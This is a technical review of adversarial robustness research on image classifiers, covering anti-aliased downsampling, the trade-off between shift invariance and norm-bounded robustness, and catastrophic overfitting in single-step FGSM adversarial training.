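As the map grows, this limit rises, while averaging shrinks the disturbance. Average pooling should therefore pass on less of a perturbation than max-pooling, whether or not aliasing occurs. The argument works best for disturbances that vary randomly across the map, because averaging doesn't reduce the effect of an attack that pushes every value in the same direction.

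Smooth activation functions helped about as much as the change in downsampling. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised accuracy under PGD by 2.5 points, and replacing it with SiLU (also called Swish) raised it by 3.5. Smooth functions create weaker high frequencies, but they also give adversarial training better gradients, so these gains do not show the effect of aliasing alone either.

Peng and colleagues tested their final networks with AutoAttack, and the smallest RobArch network beat ResNet-50 by 9.2 points. This is a much stronger test than most anti-aliased networks have had. However, the final designs combine changes to depth, width, activation and downsampling, so the result reflects their combined effect and not the contribution of any one change.

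### Attacks that only move the image

Anti-aliasing can guarantee protection against one narrow kind of attack, however strong the attack is. Michaeli and colleagues considered an attacker who may shift an ImageNet picture but not otherwise alter it. By design, their alias-free ConvNeXt gives the same answer for every shift, including fractions of a pixel, so its accuracy stayed at 81.03% under attack. An ordinary ConvNeXt fell to 77.82% when the attacker could choose among fractional shifts, and the version that moves its subsampling grid with the image fell to 76.31%. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can change individual pixels, even slightly.

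## The opposing argument: shift invariance can reduce adversarial robustness

The alias-free ConvNeXt's prediction stays the same wherever an attacker shifts the image. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this kind of invariance can make a network easier to fool with norm-bounded attacks, which make small changes to pixel values. If they are right, anti-aliasing could make a network more vulnerable to these attacks by making it more stable under shifts.

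"Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness" considers circular shifts, in which pixels that leave the image on one side re-enter on the other. It proves that invariance to these shifts can reduce robustness in linear classifiers and one kind of very wide network, then looks for the effect in ordinary trained networks.

### One dot on a grey background

Suppose a classifier must tell two images apart. In both, every pixel is grey (value 0) except one, which is white (1) in the first image and black (−1) in the second. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and checks the sign. With no other constraint, it can put all its weight on the pixel that differs. An attacker then has to change that pixel by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes, however large the image is.

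A shift-invariant classifier must give the same label wherever the dot appears. Singla and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier of this kind gives every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the mean pixel value. To see why, let w be the weights, scaled so that their squares sum to one, and let x be an image with d pixels. The classifier's average output over all d shifts of x is

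(1/d) · (Σᵢ wᵢ) · (Σᵢ xᵢ)

because each weight meets each pixel exactly once. For the white dot, the output at the least favourable shift can be no higher than this average. The pixel values sum to 1, and the weights sum to at most √d, which happens when every weight is 1/√d. The output is therefore at most 1/√d for the white dot and, by the same reasoning, at best −1/√d for the black one. With the weights scaled this way, these outputs are also L2 distances to the boundary. The margin, which is the gap between the classes, falls from 2 to 2/√d.

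A 32-by-32 image has d = 1,024, so the margin drops from 2 to 0.0625. An attacker can cross the boundary by darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/1,024, an L2 change of just over 0.031. If 255 steps separate black from white, each pixel changes by about an eighth of one step.

Networks that alias also have some shift invariance. Singla and colleagues note that a convolutional network with circular padding and a final average over all positions is invariant to shifts by any multiple of its total stride, the product of all its strides. Effective anti-aliasing extends this invariance to the shifts in between. The derivation above also works for a linear classifier with only the partial invariance. Such a classifier can concentrate its weight on the positions that the dot can reach. The table gives the L2 distance from each image to the boundary.

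| Image size and total stride | No invariance | Shifts by multiples of the total stride | All whole-pixel shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 by 32, total stride 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 224 by 224, total stride 32 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.0045 |

Going from partial to full invariance divides the distance by the total stride. If trained networks behaved like this, a filter that made them fully shift-invariant would also make them far easier to attack.

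However, most of the loss comes from requiring the classifier to be linear. Shift invariance alone reduces the L2 change an attacker needs from 1 to 0.71. For example, a shift-invariant nonlinear classifier could add the largest and smallest pixel values and check the sign of the sum. An attacker would need a change of 0.71 to defeat it at any image size, and could make this change by lowering the white dot to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5. No classifier that labels every shift correctly can do better, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only √2 apart, so at least one of the two images is within half that distance of the decision boundary.

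### When a network behaves like a linear classifier

Singla and colleagues connect the example to neural networks using earlier results on infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler method that labels a new image by comparing it with the training images. They prove that the boundary is linear when such a network has two layers and no bias terms (constants added before the ReLU), and is trained on one image and its exact negative. For the dots, the distance to the boundary is still 1 with a fully connected network, while a convolutional network that averages over all positions uses only the mean pixel value.

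The missing bias terms matter a lot because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so the part of such a network's output that distinguishes an image from its negative is always linear. With a bias, a filter could respond only to pixels brighter than, say, 0.5, and so detect a dot at any position without relying on the mean. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about what deeper networks must learn. But Singla and colleagues also trained ordinary networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, and the distances were still about 1 for the fully connected network and 1/√d for the convolutional one. Training can evidently lead a network to rely on mean brightness even when a more robust shift-invariant rule exists.

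Whether shift invariance reduces robustness also depends on the data. Singla and colleagues generated two datasets of 2,000-value signals and measured the average L2 change needed to fool each network. The first dataset contained random signals at right angles to one another. The second contained waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other.

| Signals and network | 50 signals per class | 100 signals per class | 200 signals per class |
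| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shift-invariant network was about three times easier to fool on random signals but two to three times harder to fool on waves. Singla and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to dimension. The shifted copies of a random signal spread over all 2,000 dimensions, whereas any shift of a wave is a combination of the same sine and cosine, so invariance makes only the random-signal problem higher-dimensional. Another test, which used only fully connected networks, suggested that the margin between the classes matters more than the dimension.

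The waves also show that the linear theorem has a narrow scope. Each wave has a mean of zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate the two classes. A convolutional network that separates them must be using its nonlinearity, and in this case invariance improved robustness.

### Shift consistency and robustness in trained networks

Singla and colleagues then compared networks on real images, attacking them with PGD under both norms and measuring invariance with Zhang's shift consistency. In every comparison, the networks with lower consistency were more robust to attack, especially against large perturbations.

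| Data | Less consistent, more robust | More consistent, less robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) | Fully connected networks, 16% to 21% | Convolutional networks, fully invariant by design |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, 34.8%; a sparse fully connected network, 29.2% | ResNets, above 75% |
| ImageNet, PyTorch's pretrained networks | AlexNet, 78.1% | Other architectures, above 85% |
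| ImageNet, after pretraining on a larger set | Vision transformers, 78.1% and 83.5% | ResNets, 87.2% and 88.3% |

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under attack.

These comparisons show only a correlation across architectures that differ in many other ways. AlexNet, for example, is older and much less accurate than the other ImageNet networks. Singla and colleagues rule out batch normalisation as the cause of the vulnerability by noting that AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without it. They could not rule out depth, skip connections or the kind of features each network learns. Their PGD attack used only 10 steps and one random start, so gradient masking in some networks could also distort the comparison.

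Grabinski and colleagues' MNIST experiment, described earlier, agrees only at large budgets. At small ones, their convolutional network was the more robust.

In the best-controlled experiment, Singla and colleagues varied only the padding. They trained networks on MNIST with a single convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. With more circular padding, the filter slides over more positions and the network averages the results. Consistency under shifts was 18% without padding, 30% with 16 pixels, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28, and the more consistent networks were less robust. This is better evidence that averaging over positions, the usual way convolutional networks obtain shift invariance, can reduce robustness, but it does not show that every way of obtaining invariance does.

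It also doesn't address aliasing from downsampling, because these networks never subsample. The fully invariant networks in the main MNIST comparison don't either, since they use stride 1 throughout. A direct test would take one architecture, add filters that raise its consistency, and attack both versions.

### Less aliasing, more consistency, more robustness

The FLC pooling experiments come close to that test. Grabinski and colleagues measured the consistency of a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of downsampling, all with standard training.

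| Downsampling | Clean accuracy | Shift consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 94.78% | 86.48% |
| BlurPool | 95.04% | 86.19% |
| Adaptive blur (Zou and colleagues) | 94.97% | 91.47% |
| FLC pooling | 94.66% | 94.46% |

BlurPool weakens the frequencies that alias, but it did not improve consistency. Consistency fell by 0.29 points, which is within the uncertainty of a test on 10,000 images. The adaptive blur raised consistency by 5 points, although its learned kernels may not be low-pass filters. The amount of filtering therefore does not reliably predict consistency.

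FLC pooling raised consistency by 8 points. According to the linear model, full invariance should make this network about eight times easier to attack, since its total stride is 8. Instead, accuracy under PGD rose slightly, as the previous section reported. The linear model predicted this result poorly, although the network was not fully invariant. The comparison is also inexact, because the unfiltered network's clean accuracy in the attack experiment (95.08%) suggests a different training run.

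Michaeli and colleagues separated aliasing from consistency more precisely by changing a ConvNeXt one step at a time. Each row in the table adds a change to the network in the row above, except the last, which is the network that moves its subsampling grid with the image.

| ConvNeXt on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
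| Ordinary | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Polynomial activation | 81.8% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Ideal filter before downsampling | 79.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Extra activation before the first filter | 81.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Alias-free normalisation | 80.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Enlarged maps around activations | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving grid, aliasing left in | 82.1% | 99.998% | 93.2% |

The moving grid gives almost perfect consistency for whole-pixel shifts without removing aliasing. Removing one source of aliasing can leave consistency unchanged or slightly reduce it, as happened with the normalisation step. With ideal filters at every downsampling layer, about 3% of predictions still changed under a shift until the last step dealt with the aliasing from activations.

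The ideal filters lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points because the first one blurred the photograph itself. Putting an activation before that filter recovered most of the loss. The new normalisation lowered accuracy by another 0.9 points, which Michaeli and colleagues consider the main reason the finished network is 1.1 points less accurate than the original.

The one-dot example shows that a classifier can be free of aliasing and perfectly consistent under circular shifts without being robust. The mean pixel value is the zero-frequency component, which cannot alias, and circular shifts do not change it. A classifier that uses only the mean therefore has both properties, but an invisible change in brightness can fool it.

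### Attacks that move the image

The translation attack from the end of the previous section needs no gradients, because the attacker only has to shift the image until the network makes a mistake. Michaeli and colleagues tried every shift on three grids. The whole-pixel grid has 961 shifts and the half-pixel grid has 3,969. The fractional grid covers shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, in fractions with denominators up to 12.

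| Network | No attack | Whole-pixel grid | Half-pixel grid | Fractional grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% |
| Moving grid | 82.1% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The moving grid is the better defence against whole-pixel shifts because it is as invariant to them as the alias-free network, without the same loss of accuracy. The alias-free network is better when shifts can be fractions of a pixel, as they usually are when a camera moves.

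The advantage grows on corrupted images. In a longer version of the paper, Michaeli and colleagues applied fractional shifts to ImageNet-C. As the corruptions became more severe, the share of accuracy that networks without the guarantee lost to the attack rose from about 5% to as much as 23%. Invariance learned from training images evidently carries over to unfamiliar images less well than invariance built into a network's design.

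The guarantee holds only for circular shifts with ideal interpolation, which real cameras do not produce at the image's edges. Michaeli and colleagues also tested shifts made by moving the cropping window over the original photograph, which brings in new content on one side. With shifts of up to 10 pixels, the alias-free network beat the ordinary one by 2.9 points and the moving grid by 2. Training the alias-free network took 418 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 84 for the ordinary network.

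Shift invariance does not protect against an attacker who can change pixel values, because it guarantees the same output only for shifted copies of an image. Two numbers describe a shift, whereas a norm-bounded attack on a 224-by-224 colour image can adjust 150,528 values separately. A shift is also rarely a small change under the norms used to bound these attacks. Moving a white dot by one pixel changes two pixels by the full difference between white and the background, which far exceeds the usual limits.

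Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we have it all?* that if a perturbation fools a fully shift-invariant network on one image, the shifted perturbation, which has the same size, fools it on the shifted image. Michaeli and colleagues mention Singla's result in passing, but their main experiments include no norm-bounded attacks, so it remains unclear whether the alias-free ConvNeXt is more or less robust to them than the original.

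### Training for one kind of robustness at the expense of the other

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr, 2019) proved that robustness to norm-bounded changes must trade off against robustness to spatial changes in a simple statistical model, and reported similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kamath and colleagues studied random shifts and rotations rather than the worst ones an attacker could find.

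In their theoretical model, each example has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features. Together, the weak features can predict the label with at least 97% accuracy, but a small change to each can reverse them all. If S is a classifier's accuracy on randomly shifted examples, its accuracy under attack is at most

1 − S · (1 − p)/p

When p is 0.5, the strong feature is useless, and an S of 97% would limit accuracy under attack to 3%. When p is 0.9, the limit is 89%. The same bound holds if S is ordinary accuracy on unshifted examples, so the theorem shows the danger of relying on many weak features rather than a drawback specific to shift invariance.

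Kamath and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with random translations of up to half the image's width, or with random rotations. As the range of translations or rotations grew, the networks became more stable under these transformations but easier to fool with PGD attacks. Conversely, adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets made networks less stable under shifts and rotations. The same pattern appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

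Each series used a single architecture, which avoids the main weakness of comparing AlexNet with ResNets. However, large translations push much of the image out of view and fill the gap with black, so they make the training task harder as well as teaching invariance.

Lower clean accuracy can account for much of a loss in robustness. The supplementary material of *Can we have it all?* compares PGD-trained VGG-16 networks with and without rotations of up to 180 degrees. Adding rotations raised accuracy on rotated images from 32.5% to 53.9% but lowered accuracy under PGD from about 45% to 33%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 79.6% to 54.3%, so the network with rotations kept 61% of its clean accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 57% kept without them.

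The order of training also affects the trade-off. When Kamath and colleagues trained a network for one kind of robustness and then the other, it lost much of the first. They got a better balance by training on attacked, randomly transformed images from the start and gradually increasing both the transformations and the attack budget. At least part of the trade-off therefore comes from the training procedure rather than shift invariance itself.

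## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training

In Grabinski and colleagues' experiments, an epoch of FGSM training took about a quarter as long as an epoch of PGD training. But FGSM training can fail suddenly, and the failure looks like progress if the network is tested only with FGSM.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the network gained some robustness at first. Around epoch 23, its accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM.

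Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They found that too large a step, some learning-rate schedules and some numbers of epochs make it more likely. One remedy is to test a small batch of training images with PGD during training and stop when accuracy on those attacked images drops.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving the network every few dozen batches. Accuracy under PGD dropped within about 75 batches. Over the 100 batches around the drop, it fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The only early sign came 200 to 300 batches before the drop, when the FGSM perturbations began to point away from the PGD ones. Accuracy under a three-step version of PGD instead rose to 86%, so a weak multi-step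 attack is not a reliable check for the collapse.

### Why the single step stops working

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this with

E[cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

where η is random noise within the budget. The value is 1 if the loss is linear around each image and near 0 if the gradients there are unrelated. It dropped sharply at the collapse. Once the loss curves this much, the FGSM perturbations do little harm, and the network in effect trains on unattacked images.

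Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a high value of this measure. It prevented the collapse even at large perturbation budgets, but it adds considerable computation. They also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer, so it does not require a deep network that downsamples many times.

Wong and colleagues had proposed a remedy that takes less computation, starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. They thought it worked by making the perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM always moves every colour value by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every perturbation value to +ε or −ε. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety is not essential.

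They argued instead that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation. With step size α, the root-mean-square change per colour value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For the recommended α of 1.25ε, this is about 0.89ε, or 7/255 when ε is 8/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step. The random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy was zero.

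Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation either. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes N-FGSM, which uses stronger perturbations and doesn't clip them back to the budget. N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though its perturbations are longer. Other methods adjust the step during training. *SORA* (2026) mentions one that sets the step for each image by comparing the random noise with the gradient.

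Several later accounts describe other changes that accompany the collapse:

- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, shortly beforehand, a few FGSM perturbations start to lower the loss they should raise. Penalising these cases prevents the collapse.
- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share.
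- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a trigger pattern.
- Pan finds that moving the weights from their running average to their collapsed values destroys about 70% of the robustness but changes the training loss by at most 7.5%, so training has little tendency to undo the move.

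Pan's result is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, in which FGSM accuracy doubled. That should have lowered the training loss a lot. None of these accounts fully explains why the loss becomes so curved, but aliasing is one possible reason.

### FGSM training with five kinds of downsampling

Grabinski and colleagues found that their aliasing measure rose during FGSM training as the network collapsed. They therefore expected a network that downsamples without aliasing to train more reliably. But the collapse could also cause the rise in aliasing, since a network that no longer has to resist FGSM can respond to fine detail again. In either case, the rise can serve as a warning. In their earlier experiments, stopping FGSM training according to the aliasing measure preserved much of the robustness.

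To test the idea, they trained two networks, PreAct-ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10, changing only the downsampling. The table gives accuracy in percent. All attacks, in training and evaluation, have a budget of 8/255.

| Downsampling | PreAct: clean | PreAct: FGSM | PreAct: PGD | PreAct: AutoAttack | WRN: PGD | WRN: AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 90.81 | 90.37 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 1.64 | 0.09 |
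| Unfiltered, stopped early | 82.88 | 61.71 | 11.82 | 3.76 | 31.26 | 28.54 |
| BlurPool | 86.24 | 78.36 | 1.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive blur | 90.35 | 77.39 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02 | 64.16 | 12.13 | 5.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FLC pooling | 84.81 | 58.25 | 38.41 | 36.69 | 39.48 | 38.37 |

Only FLC pooling avoided the collapse in both networks. Its robustness also looks genuine, because accuracy was less than 2 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The full AutoAttack is much better evidence against gradient masking than the Square Attack test, which used a budget of only 1/255. At that budget, the smaller FLC network kept 81.4% accuracy, but even the collapsed network kept 78.0%.

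The collapsed network kept some of the robustness it had gained. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 53.1%, whereas PGD with the same budget reduced the accuracy of a network with standard training to 7%.

FLC pooling's advantage over early stopping is probably exaggerated. The early-stopped PreAct-ResNet-18 scored 11.8% under PGD, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 36.4% against an equally strong attack by stopping plain FGSM training early. Grabinski and colleagues themselves earlier reported 39.8% for a network stopped early using PGD. These results suggest the network that scored 11.8% was stopped at a badly chosen point.

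The comparison with PGD training has a similar problem, because FLC pooling comes close to it only in a set-up where PGD training did unusually badly. In the FLC paper's table of running times, FGSM training with FLC pooling takes 34.5 seconds per epoch, less than a third as long as PGD training, and reaches 38.41% accuracy against 40.35%. The column is labelled AutoAttack, but 38.41% is the network's accuracy under PGD, and its AutoAttack accuracy is 36.69%. The 40.35% is probably PGD accuracy too, since the column also gives PGD accuracy for the early-stopped network. Even so, 40% is low for PGD training, which gave Andriushchenko and Flammarion 50.5%.

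### Results on three other datasets

Grabinski and colleagues repeated the test with PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with downsized ImageNet images. Accuracies are again percentages at 8/255.

| Downsampling | CINIC-10: PGD | CINIC-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: PGD | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 1.31 | 0.12 | 15.41 | 11.13 |
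| Unfiltered, stopped early | 27.55 | 30.76 | 15.51 | 10.88 |
| BlurPool | 1.29 | 0.20 | 16.81 | 12.43 |
| Adaptive blur | 0.05 | 0.00 | 18.68 | 6.05 |
| Wavelet pooling | 1.76 | 0.12 | 18.36 | 13.76 |
| FLC pooling | 36.28 | 49.61 | 19.83 | 15.40 |

On CINIC-10, only FLC pooling and early stopping preserved robustness. The AutoAttack figures are suspicious because FLC pooling scores 13 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though PGD should be the weaker attack. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that this is because AutoAttack is optimised for the CIFAR datasets. A gap this large could also come from a mistake in the test set-up, so the PGD figure is safer to use.

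No network collapsed on CIFAR-100. Grabinski and colleagues say that collapse comes much later in training there because the dataset has ten times as many classes. But *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) reports that FGSM training collapses on CIFAR-100 in only 30 epochs of training at a perturbation size of 6/255. A more likely reason is the learning rate, which peaked at 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and at 0.2 on CIFAR-10 in the FLC paper.

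The CIFAR-100 results are still useful because they show how the filters affect accuracy when no model collapses. FLC pooling raised accuracy by about 4 points under both FGSM and PGD, wavelet pooling by about 3 and BlurPool by just over 1. Part of FLC pooling's gain reflects a better classifier, since it also raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points. The adaptive blur scored 9.8% under FGSM and 18.7% under PGD, but these two numbers were probably swapped, since PGD is normally the stronger attack.

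Grabinski and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling on ImageNet using FGSM attacks and compared it with published networks at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM training with FLC pooling | 63.52% | 27.29% |
| FGSM training by Wong and colleagues | 55.62% | 26.24% |
| PGD training, Robustness library | 62.56% | 29.22% |
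| PGD training by Salman and colleagues | 64.02% | 34.96% |

The network with FLC pooling was less robust than both PGD-trained networks. It beat the other FGSM-trained network by 1 point, but this lead is uncertain because the table's caption lists AutoAttack and its column heading lists PGD. If the published networks were tested with AutoAttack and the new one only with PGD, the lead could disappear. The ImageNet result is also weak evidence that FLC pooling prevents collapse, since the network by Wong and colleagues has no anti-aliasing and did not collapse either.

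### What BlurPool's failure shows

BlurPool removes much of the aliasing but did not prevent the collapse. One possible reason is that training can undo a partial filter. A [1,2,1] blur leaves 15% of the amplitude of a wave at frequency 3π/4, so a network could restore the wave to full strength by amplifying it about sevenfold in the convolution before the blur. FLC pooling multiplies such a wave by zero, so no weight can restore it. If even a little high-frequency signal is enough for the collapse, a filter would have to remove that signal completely to prevent it.

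An experiment in the FLC paper's appendix casts doubt on this explanation. Grabinski and colleagues worried that FLC pooling might discard too much, so they also downsampled each feature map in the ordinary way and added the result to the FLC output, which brings the aliases back. Another version added only the downsampled high frequencies.

| Downsampling during FGSM training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
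| --- | --- | --- |
| FLC pooling | 84.81% | 38.41% |
| FLC pooling plus ordinary downsampling | 85.37% | 38.30% |
| FLC pooling plus high frequencies only | 85.38% | 38.02% |

Neither version collapsed. Grabinski and colleagues concluded that the extra path was not worth adding, but the result matters more as a test of their explanation. If the two outputs have equal weight, their sum contains the low frequencies twice and the aliases once. For white noise, the aliased part then has three quarters of the variance of the rest, compared with about a sixth for a [1,2,1] BlurPool. By this measure, the network with the extra path stayed robust despite having more aliasing than the BlurPool network, which collapsed.

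This is not conclusive. The models with an extra path are 0.004 megabytes larger, enough for about a thousand weights, so training may have been able to reduce the extra path's contribution. Even so, the path was available throughout training, and the network did not learn to evade the attack through it. The results also come from single runs, and collapse depends partly on chance.

FLC pooling also leaves the frequencies below the limit at full strength, whereas BlurPool weakens them, and it makes each output depend on the whole feature map. Either difference could matter. A fairer comparison would use a long kernel with a nearly flat response up to the limit and a steep drop after it. If this kernel also prevented the collapse in repeated runs, the quality of the filter would be the likely reason.

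### Causing the collapse with added patterns

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by making networks collapse at budgets where they normally would not. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own pattern v(y) and added it to every image of that class:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

The patterns are coarse arrangements of +1 and −1, so β is the amount by which each colour value changes. With budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on ordinary CIFAR-10 does not collapse. On the altered images, the outcome depended on the strength of the pattern:

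- When β was well below ε, the network ignored the patterns and was about as robust as usual.
- When β was close to ε, the network collapsed and its robust accuracy fell to zero.
- When β was well above ε, the patterns alone were enough to classify the images robustly.

A simplified case with two classes shows why the middle range is special. Let the pattern be +u for one class and −u for the other, where u is a unit vector, and suppose that every original image has a component along u of size at most γ. If β is larger than γ, a classifier that uses only the component along u is right on every image, but it withstands only L2 perturbations smaller than β − γ. So when β lies between γ and γ + ε, the pattern is enough to classify clean images but not attacked ones, and a robust network must also use the content of the original images.

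To see what the networks had learned, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images with the right patterns, with no patterns, and with patterns from the wrong classes. With β at 8/255 and ε at 6/255, the network trained by standard training relied entirely on the patterns, while the PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the photographs. The FGSM-trained network at first behaved like the PGD-trained one, but it collapsed at around epoch 8 and then used only the patterns.

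The curvature of the loss rose steeply in both kinds of adversarial training, then levelled off with PGD but rose sharply with FGSM, ending about 100 times higher than with PGD. When the researchers removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, curvature stayed low and no combination of β and ε that they tried caused a collapse. They conclude that a network becomes more nonlinear in order to combine easy features with harder, more robust ones. The added nonlinearity happens to defeat FGSM, and the network can then drop the harder features and still score well in training.

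They caused the same collapse on CIFAR-100, SVHN, TinyImageNet and a 100-class version of ImageNet, as well as in a larger network and with L2 attacks. On the ImageNet version, even PGD with 50 steps found no adversarial examples after the collapse, but AutoAttack showed that the network was not robust. A PGD result alone may therefore not show that a method has prevented the collapse.

The added patterns are coarse, which suggests that the features behind the collapse need not be high-frequency. Random patterns had the same effect. However, turning smooth waves into patterns of +1 and −1 gives them sharp edges, which contain high frequencies. After the collapse, the FGSM perturbations also shifted from low frequencies to high ones. So a coarse feature could lead the network to defeat FGSM, and the network could do so by using high frequencies and perhaps aliasing. Training a network with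 FLC pooling on the altered images would test this directly. If that network also collapsed, aliasing from downsampling could not be how it defeats FGSM.

### Low-pass images and a larger budget

In another experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images before training and did not change the network. The table gives accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

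| Training and budget | Original images | Low-pass images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 29.2% | 28.4% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, removing only a few of the highest image frequencies prevented the collapse. High frequencies in the images therefore contribute to it, but this does not show that aliasing does. The network may have relied on fine detail directly, or that detail may have contributed only after it aliased in the strided layers. Filtering the images prevents both, so it cannot distinguish between them. A network that keeps its feature maps at full resolution could, because it would retain fine detail without downsampling that could alias it.

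Some of this detail may come from aliasing. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that the makers of CIFAR-10 shrank larger photographs in a way that left many non-robust features at high frequencies. An anti-aliased network cannot undo aliasing already present in its input.

They also tested FLC pooling with their own training recipe. At 8/255, it prevented the collapse and reached 45.9% accuracy under PGD, which independently confirms the main result of Grabinski and colleagues. At 16/255, accuracy was 0.0%, even though PGD training reaches 29.2% at that budget, so the network could have learned a more robust solution. No amount of low-pass filtering the images helped at 16/255 either.

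FLC pooling removes all downsampling aliases at any perturbation budget, yet training collapses at 16/255, so these aliases are not necessary for collapse. They may still make it more likely at smaller budgets. ReLU can introduce aliases at both 8/255 and 16/255, but an explanation based on them would have to account for why FLC pooling is enough to prevent collapse at 8/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the harmful features do not always come from high frequencies or aliasing, although they still consider anti-aliasing promising.

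FLC pooling also has no clear advantage over simpler remedies at 8/255. Under equally strong PGD attacks, it scored 45.9%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported 45.6% for a random start and 45.4% for a step of 7/255, both with early stopping. Shortening the step takes no extra computation and does not change the aliasing in the network.

### FGSM training with ASAP

In the ASAP paper, Grabinski and colleagues again trained networks on FGSM attacks at 8/255, using three random seeds per network. The table gives accuracy under PGD with the standard deviation.

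| Network | Unfiltered | FLC pooling | ASAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 21.1% ± 14.9 | 32.2% ± 0.7 | 32.7% ± 0.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 23.4% ± 16.4 | 29.7% ± 11.8 | 37.6% ± 0.2 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.5% ± 0.4 | 33.2% ± 0.2 | 33.2% ± 0.1 |

The large standard deviations indicate how often the networks collapsed. The figures for the unfiltered ResNet-18 are consistent with two runs ending at about 32% and the third near zero, and those for the unfiltered Wide ResNet-50-2 with two runs at about 35% and one near zero. By the same calculation, one of the three Wide ResNets with FLC pooling ended at about 13% and the other two at about 38%. FLC pooling therefore does not seem to reliably prevent the loss of robustness, even at 8/255.

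ASAP had no such failure in nine runs. As noted earlier, reduced aliasing cannot explain ASAP's advantage over FLC pooling. The difference could easily be chance, since only one run out of three failed.

The unfiltered PreAct-ResNet-18 did not collapse in any run, although the same architecture had ended at 0.16% in the FLC paper. The two papers list the same number of epochs, batch size, learning rates and weight decay, so the earlier collapse must have been due to an unreported difference or to chance. Without a collapse to prevent, FLC pooling and ASAP improved accuracy under PGD by only 0.7 points.

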